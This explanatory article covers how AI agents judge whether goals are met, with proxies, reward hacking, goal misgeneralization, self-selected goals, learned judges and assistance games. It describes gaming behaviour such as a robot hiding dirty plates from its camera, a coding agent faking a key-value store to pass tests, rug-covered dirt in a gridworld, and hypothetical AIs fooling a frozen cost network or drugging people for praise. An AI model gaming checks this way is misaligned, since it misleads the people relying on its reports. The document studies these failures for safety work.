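# Defining an objective whose satisfaction an AI system can estimate

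## From a wanted outcome to a signal a machine can check

Defining an objective whose satisfaction an AI system can estimate requires deciding what the system should bring about and giving it a way to judge whether it has done so. A person or the system itself may make that decision. The problem arises for any machine that acts over many steps and has to decide when its work is finished, such as a robot, a program that writes software, or a chatbot running an errand on the web. The system bases its judgement on measurements, but people usually want an outcome, such as a clean kitchen or a program that works, rather than the measurements themselves.

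The problem is easy to miss in games, because a game comes with a score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out that tasks like ordering food or running a business have no such score, and that the user understands the objective only implicitly.

Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear away the dirty dishes. The robot judges its success using a camera that shows the table, counter and sink, but not the inside of the cupboards or dishwasher. The camera image is the same whether the robot loads the dirty dishes into the dishwasher or shuts them in a cupboard.

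### Goals, rewards and partial views

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a goal, whether a machine's or a person's, as a representation with two properties. First, it directs behaviour. Someone with the goal of running the Boston marathon trains, eats well and turns up at the starting line because those things make success likelier. Second, it combines with other goals and with knowledge of the world. A runner who also wants to avoid injury still trains but lengthens the runs gradually. If the runner then learns that stretching prevents injuries, they add it to their routine, although their goals have stayed the same. Psychologists use this second property to tell goals from habits. For example, if they move the water in a maze and a rat with little training stops going to the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal.

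A robot that always carries plates to the same door has something like a habit, whereas a robot with a goal could adapt to a broken dishwasher by washing the plates in the sink. The same flexibility becomes a problem if the robot's actual goal is to get a passing verdict from the camera, because it will then use what it knows about the camera's blind spots and hide dirty plates in the cupboard.

Combining goals also takes care. Abel and Ho describe a rat with two good routes to a large cheese, one by way of a blue morsel and the other by way of a pink one. Averaging the routes may send the rat straight to the large cheese, so that it misses both morsels. Someone who wants the dishes cleared and nothing broken needs a robot that plans for both goals at once, rather than one that blends a fast routine with a careful one.

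Most of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, gives the standard definitions. An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, here the robot's control software. The *environment* is what it acts on, here the kitchen and everyone in it. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far. A *reward* is a number attached to what happens at each step, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward. *Utility*, a broader term from decision theory, is a number for how good an outcome is. When the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it weights the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability.

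Abel and Ho describe reward as a notation for a preference, which ranks some ways of behaving above others. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing on its own. Two utility functions can assign different numbers and still express the same preference. Some preferences cannot be expressed by any reward function of the simplest kind.

Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that an agent gains by finishing sooner. Suppose the factor is 0.99 per step, and the robot receives a single reward of 1 when the camera check passes. Loading the dishwasher takes 60 steps, so the discounted reward is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. Putting the dishes in the cupboard takes 10 steps, so the discounted reward is about 0.90. A robot that maximizes discounted reward will therefore use the cupboard, even though every component works as designed.

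Under *partial observation*, an agent's observations reveal only part of the state of the world. Murphy's survey gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building. An image of a bare counter could likewise come from many different kitchens. The agent can keep a *belief state*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, and update it with each observation. Murphy (2026) writes in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* that an agent with a partial view cannot in general observe directly whether it has succeeded, so it needs an internal model that estimates success as a number between 0 and 1.

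### The five links

Between what the person in the kitchen wants and what reaches the robot's software lies a chain of five links.

| Link | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | The outcome people actually want, whether or not anyone has put it into words | Washed dishes, nothing broken, a kitchen ready for dinner |
| Stated goal | The instruction or description people give for it | "Clear away the dirty dishes" |
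| Formal objective | The stated goal in a form a machine can compute with | Every dish that was dirty at the start is now in the dishwasher |
| Satisfaction estimator | Whatever turns evidence into a verdict, or a probability, that the objective holds | An image classifier that returns "satisfied" when it detects no dirty dish |
| Evidence | The measurements that reach the estimator | Pictures from the camera above the counter |

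When people put a wish into words, they leave out what they take for granted. The instruction in the kitchen, for example, never mentions washing. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program kept a seed and regenerated them when asked. Nobody had written down that the program must store what its clients supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought of this requirement either.

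Turning a request into a formal objective forces a choice between readings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the example of removing duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, and another returns 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs twice. Both readings are precise enough to test, so a program can pass every test for the wrong one. Lahiri argues that only the user can settle which specification is correct. The formal objective in the table has a similar flaw, because it requires the dishes to be in the dishwasher but doesn't require anyone to switch it on.

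The estimator loses more information, because it usually applies a simpler rule than the objective does. The objective concerns where each dish is, but the classifier responds to what is in the picture, so it implicitly assumes that a dish outside the picture has been put where it belongs. Estimators also misread the evidence they have. Roboticists increasingly use vision-language models, which process images and text together, to decide whether a robot's attempt succeeded. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 detectors built on such models and found a systematic bias towards reporting success when the evidence was ambiguous.

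Finally, the evidence may not contain the relevant fact. If washed dishes and hidden dishes produce the same picture, no classifier of single pictures can tell them apart. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a well-known earlier example, a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so covers the mess up or closes its eyes. The paper attributes the problem to the kind of task, because the robot has to bring about a state of the external world that it can confirm only through imperfect perception.

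Amodei and colleagues also noted that, in principle, some reward function defined on the agent's own actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. The kitchen example makes this plausible, since the robot's log records that it put plates in a cupboard, and an estimator that read the log could catch the trick. But they warned that such a function often depends on long, complicated histories, which makes it too hard to use in practice.

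Replacing the classifier with a person does not by itself help, because someone watching the same camera would also approve the empty counter. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. If those people see only part of what happened, training favours whatever looks good to them.

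The same act can therefore come from faults at different links. Under the objective in the table, hiding the plates is a violation that the evidence fails to show, so the repair is to add another sensor or check the cupboard. If the designer had instead written "no dirty dish on any open surface", hiding the plates would meet the objective and the camera's result would be correct, so the designer would need to rewrite the objective.

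Krentsel and colleagues make a similar distinction for software. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, and the *model gap* is the difference between the conditions the evaluation assumes and those of the real world. The key-value store had both, since a requirement was missing and the test values were predictable. Fixing either problem would not have fixed the other. They argue that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed.

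In some bounded cases, a designer can state a property completely and check it for every input. For example, an adder for 8-bit numbers should return (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, and a designer can test all 65,536 pairs. This check covers only that property, so the adder's timing and power consumption would need their own requirements.

### False passes and false fails

A picture without dirty dishes is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. A verdict based on a proxy can be wrong in two directions. In a *false pass* the verdict is "satisfied" although the intended goal is unmet: the plates are in the cupboard and the classifier approves the bare counter. In a *false fail* the verdict is "not satisfied" although all is well: the dishes are washed and put away, but a clean bowl with a rust-coloured glaze stands on the counter and the classifier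 labels it dirty. (A *sound* test gives no false passes, and a *complete* test no false fails.)

False fails and false passes have different consequences. After a false fail, the robot washes a clean bowl again, perhaps several times, and somebody will probably notice. After a false pass, it stops, and nobody learns of the error until they open the cupboard. If the verdict is also used as a training reward, a false pass reinforces the behaviour that produced it. *Proxy pursuit* is behaviour that raises the proxy without achieving the intended goal. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the system is trained or scored on a reward signal.

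*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an experiment close to the dish example. A grid of 25 cells contains four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or lay a rug over it. A simple sensor counts the cells where it detects no dirt. The bin's cell never counts, so the maximum score is 24, and an agent that does nothing scores 20.

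Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that covered dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing to the bin. The other scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches on average. Osei then trained a neural network on one fixed layout, using only the sensor's signal. Its final policy scored 23, used the rug twice and delivered nothing.

A second network learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning and was penalized for using the rug and for ending a run with dirt still on board. It also scored 23 but delivered two patches, so the same score covered two different outcomes.

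Osei explains the difference with an accounting identity for this small world:

gain in the sensor's count = patches delivered + patches covered or still on board.

The penalty equals the last term, so it measures the gap between proxy and goal exactly. The figures for the first network are slightly inconsistent, since a score of 23 implies a gain of three over the starting 20, but Osei's tally gives two. This discrepancy does not affect the contrast between the two networks, though that contrast is based on a single final run of each. The larger limitation is that Osei had to know every way the dirt could escape the sensor before writing the penalty.

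### Three questions about one cupboard

When the householder finds dirty plates in the cupboard, there are three separate questions to ask. Did people choose the right objective? Can the system tell whether it has met that objective? Is the system trying to meet it?

Discussions often conflate these three because any of them can explain why the dirty plates ended up in a cupboard. The designer may have written the wrong objective, such as "no dirty dish in sight". Or the objective may have been right, but the robot mistook a cupboard for the dishwasher and had no camera inside to correct the error. In a less obvious case, the dishwasher stood to the left of the sink in every training kitchen, and the robot learned to carry plates to the door on the left. Its training feedback was always correct, but in a new kitchen the door on the left belongs to a cupboard, so the robot fills the cupboard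 with dirty plates.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In a simulated 3D world, the agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and was penalised repeatedly, although its observations included its past reward. It still steered skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They count this as a loss of capability rather than pursuit of a wrong goal.

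Shah and colleagues define what a system is "trying" to do by its behaviour. Its goal is a task that its behaviour can be viewed as performing well, and the definition does not require an inner representation of the goal or anything like a desire. Several goals can fit the same training record. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, because the two went together in training. The paper reserves the term *goal misspecification* for a faulty training objective, and notes that a system can have a faulty objective and also learn an unintended goal.

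Older work divides the problem in similar ways. Leike and colleagues separate aligning a reward model, a learned estimate of what the user wants, from aligning the policy trained on it. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents into those from a wrong objective, those from a correct objective that is impractical to evaluate often, and those from poor training data or an inadequate model despite a correct objective. Their last group is broader than the question of whether a system is trying, because it also includes incompetence and accidents during exploration.

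Each explanation calls for a different fix. If the robot had the right objective but mistook a cupboard for the dishwasher, a camera in every cupboard would help, while rewriting the objective would not. If the robot had learned to go left, the camera would correctly return "not satisfied", but the robot might well keep filling the cupboard.

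## A module that selects a goal and declares it achieved

In the kitchen example, a person gives the robot its goal. The design in Murphy's 2026 note lets the robot choose the goal and decide when it has been achieved, which are usually decided by the designer or set by the environment. The idea comes from *The goal-directed frame for general agents* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2026). The agent in that paper sees the full state of its world and can look up whether it has reached a goal, whereas Murphy's agent sees only part of the state and has to estimate. Murphy provides equations and training rules but no experiments. The equations separate choosing a goal from judging whether it has been achieved, so we can trace how an error in one affects the other.

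### One step of the loop

The agent's memory summarizes what it has observed so far. A *goal selector* picks a goal. A policy reads the memory and the goal and outputs an action and a *done* flag (0 or 1). A *satisfaction model*, Murphy's version of a satisfaction estimator, estimates whether the goal has been met by outputting a number from 0 to 1.

1. The policy outputs an action and a flag.
2. The world changes, and the robot receives a new observation and perhaps a reward.
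3. The robot updates its memory.
4. If the flag was 0, the goal stays the same. If the flag was 1, the selector picks a new goal using the updated memory.

The fourth step commits the robot to its goal, because a robot that drew a new goal at every step might carry a plate halfway to the sink and then turn to the floor. The robot keeps its memory when the goal changes, since it should still know where it left the plates after it moves on to the floor.

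*Subjective functions* (2025), a theory of agents that select their own reward function, mentions the risk that such an agent will persist with a poor goal. Murphy's robot faces a version of this risk if the dishwasher breaks. The robot can leave a goal only by setting the flag, so it must either keep trying or declare the goal done and accept a penalty.

The satisfaction model has the form

σ = σ(g | z, a, o′, z′),

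where g is the goal, z the memory before the action, a the action, o′ the observation that follows and z′ the updated memory. The true state of the kitchen does not appear, but the robot's own action does.

The number σ then enters the robot's internal reward:

r̄ = [(1 − d) + dσ] r + d(1 − σ) r_min.

Here d is the done flag, r is the reward from outside, and r_min is a large penalty, at least as bad as the worst reward the environment can give. When d is 0, the formula reduces to r. When d is 1, it becomes σr + (1 − σ)r_min, an average of the ordinary reward and the penalty, weighted by the robot's own estimate, σ. If the plates are in the cupboard but σ is 1, the robot receives no penalty.

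Murphy gives two ways to value a goal. The first counts only the rewards received until the goal is declared achieved. The second adds the value of the best goal available afterwards, so a robot with two equally good ways to finish the dishes prefers the one that leaves it free to start on something else. The second suits a robot that works all day, but an attractive next goal also gives the robot a reason to finish the current one early.

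The penalty predates Murphy's note. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent receives the largest possible penalty if it ends in the final state of a different task. Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022), in *World Value Functions*, applied a similar penalty to goals that the agent chooses itself and tested it in Four Rooms, a small grid maze where the agent can declare done on any square. Each move gives a reward of -0.1. When the agent declares done, it receives 10 if the square is the goal of the current task, and it receives the penalty if the square is not the one it had chosen.

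Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that, in worlds without randomness, the original reward always equals the maximum of the agent's internal reward over all goals. Wherever the agent stops, the goal that matches its square incurs no penalty, so the internal reward for that goal equals the true reward. The internal reward for every other goal is no higher, so the maximum is the reward for the goal the agent reached.

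That proof assumes a perfect check. In a grid maze, the check compares two positions, but in Murphy's kitchen the check is σ, so maximizing over goals may select the goal that σ overrates most.

### Where the satisfaction model gets its labels

The satisfaction model learns from past attempts, each with a label y for whether the robot met the goal. Training reduces the loss

−[y log σ + (1 − y) log(1 − σ)].

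Suppose the robot has hidden the plates and the model outputs 0.99. The correct label of 0 gives a loss of about 4.6, and training lowers the estimate sharply, whereas a mistaken label of 1 gives a loss of about 0.01 and changes almost nothing.

Murphy points out that using the model's own output as y when no label is available provides no learning signal. The update to the model's output is proportional to σ − y, which is zero when y equals σ. However wrong σ is, the model would not correct it, and would keep rating hidden plates at 0.99.

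The label therefore has to come from somewhere else, and Murphy lists four possible sources. The environment may supply it, as a game does when it registers a win. The robot may observe a certificate, such as a signal from the dishwasher that it has finished a full load. The outcome may become clear in hindsight, for instance when somebody opens the cupboard at dinner time. Or the robot may compute a label from its belief state, by adding up the probabilities of all the states in which the goal holds.

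The belief state is the easiest of these sources to use and the least independent. If the robot takes a bare counter as near-proof that the dishwasher is full, the labels will repeat that mistake and the satisfaction model will learn it. Where no independent source exists, Murphy treats satisfaction as a hidden quantity and infers it from weaker evidence.

Labels also cover only the tasks that people have checked. A robot may have a thousand labelled attempts at washing dishes and none at descaling a kettle, but its selector can still choose descaling as a goal, and its satisfaction model will still output a score for it.

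### Always done and never done

Murphy warns that training can produce two useless behaviors. If the flag is 1 at every step, each goal lasts one step and the selector directs every step. If the flag is always 0, the first goal lasts forever and the selector never runs again. The agent may still collect a lot of outside reward in either case, since a good enough policy, or a selector that picks goals often enough, can control the robot on its own. Outside reward alone therefore does little to make the agent divide its work into sensible goals.

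The remedy is an extra term in the training objective that regulates how long goals last. It might penalise the agent for each new decision, set a minimum duration or favour certain lengths. All of these control how often the robot declares a goal achieved, but not whether the declaration is true, so a robot could satisfy them all by hiding the plates and waiting for a plausible number of steps.

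The household agent in *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) chooses its activities according to a set of values. Without an outside signal that a task is done, such an agent can keep cleaning a table that is already clean. The design gives diminishing credit for similar actions, but still allows the agent to clean two different tables. An evaluator decides which actions count as similar, so the repetition stops only if the evaluator judges similarity well.

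### Why the selector prefers goals it misjudges

In the simplest form of Murphy's design, the selector picks the goal with the highest value, and that value comes from the internal reward. The following example applies the equations to invented numbers and is not a result from Murphy's note.

Suppose the robot can choose between wiping the table, which the camera sees completely, and loading the dishwasher, whose inside the camera cannot see. The outside reward is 0 in both cases, the penalty is −100, and the robot must declare done at the deadline.

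| | Goal A: wipe the table | Goal B: load the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| How often the robot truly meets it | 95% | 60% |
| The satisfaction model's estimate | 95% | 99% |
| Value according to the estimate | 0.05 × (−100) = −5 | 0.01 × (−100) = −1 |
| Value according to the true rate | −5 | 0.40 × (−100) = −40 |

The selector picks B even though the robot does worse at B than at A. The robot's satisfaction model misses most of the failures at B, and the penalty applies only to failures the model detects.

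Raising the penalty to −1,000 does not help, because A's value becomes −50 and B's becomes −10. Without the deadline, the robot could do even better by never declaring done, which scores 0. A small penalty for each step, like the 0.1 in Four Rooms, would remove that advantage but leave B ahead of A.

The bias grows with the number of goals the selector can choose from. Suppose there are 20 goals, each with an 80% chance of being met. For each goal, the model independently has a 90% chance of estimating this correctly and a 10% chance of estimating 99% instead. The selector will pick an overrated goal whenever there is one, so the chance that the model is wrong about the chosen goal is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, compared with 10% for any given goal.

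This process can partly correct itself, because the robot attempts the goals it overrates. If independent labels arrive afterwards, they correct those estimates. But if nobody ever opens the dishwasher, the estimate for B stays at 99%. Underrated goals stay underrated, because the robot passes over them and collects no evidence about them.

### Training the selector on outside reward

In Murphy's full training scheme, the internal reward only teaches the robot how to reach each goal. The selector learns which goal to choose from the total reward that the environment gives over time. If the householder inspects the dishwasher every evening and rewards the robot for clean dishes, the 40% of failures at goal B will reduce that total, and the selector can learn to prefer A.

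This works as long as the householder looks inside. If the reward comes from an app that reads the same kitchen camera, goal B again receives the full reward. Under this scheme, the satisfaction model no longer chooses the goal, but whoever measures the outside reward now has to deal with the difficulty.

Training the policy on the outside reward also has a drawback. That reward contains no direct penalty for a false "done", so a robot that stops early loses only the reward it would have received by continuing. Murphy suggests that designers who want a direct penalty can train the policy on the internal reward instead, but this brings σ back into the objective. Whenever the robot declares done, the internal reward rises with σ at a rate of r − r_min, which is 100 in the example above. If training can also adjust the satisfaction model to raise this reward, it will push the model towards approving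 everything. Murphy's scheme lets designers block this adjustment, and training on the labels counteracts the push, but the risk remains if a designer forgets the block and has few labels.

### A judge that cannot change

Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machines addressed the problem of a corruptible judge by making the judge unchangeable. In the slides of LeCun (2022), a *configurator* sets up the other modules for the task at hand, a world model predicts outcomes, and a cost module computes the agent's "discomfort". The agent looks for actions that keep discomfort low. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot. The *critic* is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost.

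The configurator has roughly the same role as Murphy's goal selector, since it can adjust the cost to produce different behaviour at different times. LeCun made the intrinsic cost immutable to stop the agent from drifting into bad behaviour. This prevents the agent from retraining the intrinsic cost to rate every outcome as good.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a fixed cost module can still be fooled. LeCun had suggested that the intrinsic cost might include social drives, such as pleasure at the joy of nearby people, but didn't say how to build them. Byrnes guessed that the builders would have people score video frames for how happy or how much in pain the humans in them are, train a neural network to predict the scores, and freeze that network inside the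 cost module.

Such an AI might discover that films of happy people score well, start to edit its own, and find odd textures that score far higher than any real scene. It has then found an input on which the network errs, without altering the network. The critic has the same weakness, because it must evaluate plans unlike those it was trained on. A planner that searches widely for low predicted cost will tend to find plans that the critic misjudges, just as the selector found goal B.

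In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI might keep people on a heroin drip so that they praise it constantly. The fault here lies in the objective rather than the network, since the people really are praising the AI and even a perfectly accurate network would score the scene highly.

Byrnes supports the argument with thought experiments and directs it at his own reconstruction of a few sentences by LeCun. A different intrinsic cost might work better, and one reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture for this purpose. The argument about the frozen network is harder to answer because it applies to any learned score that a capable planner tries to optimize.

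### Agents that invent both the goal and the test

A hard-wired cost function is of little use to an agent that keeps inventing new goals, because each goal needs its own test. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys such agents. An autotelic agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end", generates its own goals and learning signals. In ordinary multi-goal training, engineers supply a list of goals and a reward function for each, whereas an autotelic agent has to learn to represent goals, generate them and measure its own progress.

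Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description, such as a target position or a sentence, paired with a *goal-achievement function* that measures progress towards it. Under this definition, the function determines what achieving the goal means, so an agent that follows it cannot be wrong about its own goal. This is harmless while the agent is only practising skills. But people already have a meaning in mind for a sentence such as "find a red object", and a function that accepts orange objects will produce false passes.

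*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, setting its own tasks and judging the results. One copy of GPT-4 proposes each task, with the aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible. The system writes a program to carry out the task and runs it. A separate GPT-4 agent receives the task and the player's current state, decides whether the program succeeded and, if it failed, suggests what to change. Programs that pass are added to a skill library for later use. After four failed rounds, the system moves on to another task.

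Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced one part at a time. Removing self-verification reduced the number of items by 73%, the largest drop for any of the three kinds of feedback they tested. Replacing the proposed tasks with a random sequence reduced it by 93%. Both choosing the goal and checking whether it was achieved therefore mattered a great deal, although the experiment does not show how often self-verification passed a failed task.

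Wang and colleagues describe errors in both the verifier and the task proposer. The verifier sometimes did not count spider string in the inventory as evidence that the player had beaten a spider, so it wrongly marked the task as failed. The task proposer sometimes proposed obtaining a copper sword, which was impossible because the game had no such item.

Voyager's tasks were unusually easy to judge because most involved obtaining things, and Minecraft supplies an exact list of what the player is carrying. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later extension that adds images, explains that the original curriculum concentrated on collecting resources because its language model could read only text. For buildings, where success depends on shape, Wang and colleagues had people look at the structure and give the critique instead. In effect, they limited the system to goals its judge could check, the opposite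 of what the selector does with goal B.

The language model writes more in *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024). It describes a task, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and then writes the program for the simulated world, including the reward and the rule for when an attempt ends. Another model call compares the task with similar ones in an archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new. A simulated robot then trains on the task, and an automatic success detector determines whether it has succeeded.

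The separate detector is necessary because an attempt can end without success. In the bridge example, the attempt ends when the robot falls off. A high reward doesn't guarantee success either, because the robot is rewarded for progress across the bridge and could collect much of that reward without reaching the other side.

Faldor and colleagues let a language model judge which tasks are interesting because earlier systems that optimized an explicit measure of interestingness had developed pathologies. Choosing a goal had thus already run into the same problem that affects judging whether it has been achieved. If a generated program fails to compile, their system returns the error message to the model for up to five repair attempts, but this check doesn't catch a program that compiles and rewards the wrong thing.

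The detector's result also affects what the system tries next. The system archives tasks that pass as examples to build harder ones on, and tasks that fail repeatedly as failures. If the detector wrongly reports that the robot crossed the bridge, the model might propose a longer bridge with faster segments, even though the robot has never crossed the first one.

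## Inferring the objective from instructions and examples

Even when a householder rather than a goal selector supplies the goal, the robot must work out what the householder meant. It can treat "clear away the dirty dishes" as the definition of success or as evidence about what the householder wants. If it treats the instruction as evidence, it assigns a probability to each of a set of candidate objectives and revises those probabilities as it learns more.

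### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to the most explicit instruction a designer can give, a reward function. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The engineer writes a reward with lawns and dirt paths in mind, but the robot then encounters lava, which the engineer hadn't considered.

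Their central assumption is that a designer tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the training environment. As a formula:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

Here w\* lists the true weights, meaning how much the designer really values each feature, such as a step on grass. The designer wrote down w̃ instead. A robot following w̃ in the training environment would encounter each feature some average number of times, and φ̃ lists those averages, so w\*·φ̃ is the true value of the resulting behaviour. The number β expresses how good the robot assumes the designer to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of any candidate w for the true weights:

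P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. Without division by Z(w), a candidate would score higher just for assigning high reward to all behaviour.

The training map contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward function the designer writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the designer's reward function doesn't change the robot's probability distribution over the lava weight.

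Uncertainty about the reward for lava does not by itself keep the robot out of it. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −10 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward treats lava as neutral and takes the shortcut through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample possible weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across those samples, which leads it around the lava.

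The experiments used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot could identify each terrain type directly, the method reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally drove through it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers per cell. The method still did well if the designer had fitted the reward to those numbers. Every method did worse if the designer had first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and target, because the classifier had to give lava one of those three labels and sometimes labelled it "target".

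The caution also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs its set of candidate objectives to include one close to the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

### Assistance games

An *assistance game* builds such exchanges into the task. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. Because the robot's reward depends on the person's actual goal rather than their approval, it gains from any question that would improve its next action. It can also gain by deferring to the person. If the person takes a plate back out of the dishwasher, that is evidence about the goal, and a robot that ignores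 it can expect a lower reward.

For years researchers could solve only toy versions of this problem, with perhaps a dozen possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) scaled the idea up to a Minecraft game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan it cannot see, and each correct block earns 1 point while each wrong one loses 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to choose an action.

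With a simulated partner, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 200 to 158. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the others. It could only move, place and break blocks, so it learned from corrections without asking questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models, in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. That judge would be a satisfaction estimator and could itself wrongly pass tasks the assistant hadn't completed.

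Whether a person can correct a robot's belief about their goal depends partly on how the robot interprets their actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot and a person stacking blocks into one of two shapes. Someone who wants the first shape must put the next block at the side. Someone who wants the second can put it at the side or on top, and a robot that reads actions literally assumes they do each half the time. If the robot starts with a 30% belief in the first shape and sees a block go to the side, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%, so the robot still builds the second shape. Once it is more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, a person who wants the first cannot correct it with the next block.

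The robot can solve this by reading the move as a message. A person who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side indicates the first. Critics object that this assumes people choose their moves to signal what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that reads actions this way is more responsive to the person in any case.

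Assistance games also have a computational limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated games. Over many rounds, the average reward of the person and the AI approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers doubt. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed learning algorithm.

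### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose the householder leaves a roasting pan in the sink every night. They may like it to soak, or they may mean to wash it and never get round to it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. It usually settles such cases by assuming that people choose well apart from random mistakes, but putting things off is a systematic one.

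*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even a robot that could perfectly predict the person's every action would find many pairs that fit those actions.

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
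|---|---|
| A clean pan | Sensibly, but puts things off |
| Nothing at all | Acts this way whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what they do at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what they do at each moment | Always picks the worst action |
| A dirty pan | The first planner with its preferences reversed |

Preferring the simplest explanation probably wouldn't pick out the sensible one, which is in the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The three middle rows are among the simplest because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself, while the first row also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. The last row needs only two more minus signs than the first, so it is almost as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the results about the other rows for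 any reasonable programming language, but only conjecture that the sensible explanation is complex. Without further assumptions, whatever the robot does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. A designer could build in a few of these *normative assumptions* and let the robot learn the rest. Leike and colleagues similarly assumed that a machine can learn people's intentions from enough feedback, since most humans manage to learn them. However, people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

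*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, gives a more specific reply. It also favors simple goals, but it adds the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want, meaning they do better than someone acting at random. This assumption counts heavily against the explanation that the person always picks the worst action. The explanation that the person wants exactly what they do fits the assumption perfectly, so only the preference for simple goals counts against it. The proposal leaves open, as a question for experiments, whether the person would endorse the goal this method finds.

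Laidlaw and colleagues avoided the problem by showing participants the plan of the house. Because the goal was known, they could learn a model of how people build, including their mistakes, and then use it to infer unknown goals. This works for houses, but nobody can draw up a plan of everything a householder wants.

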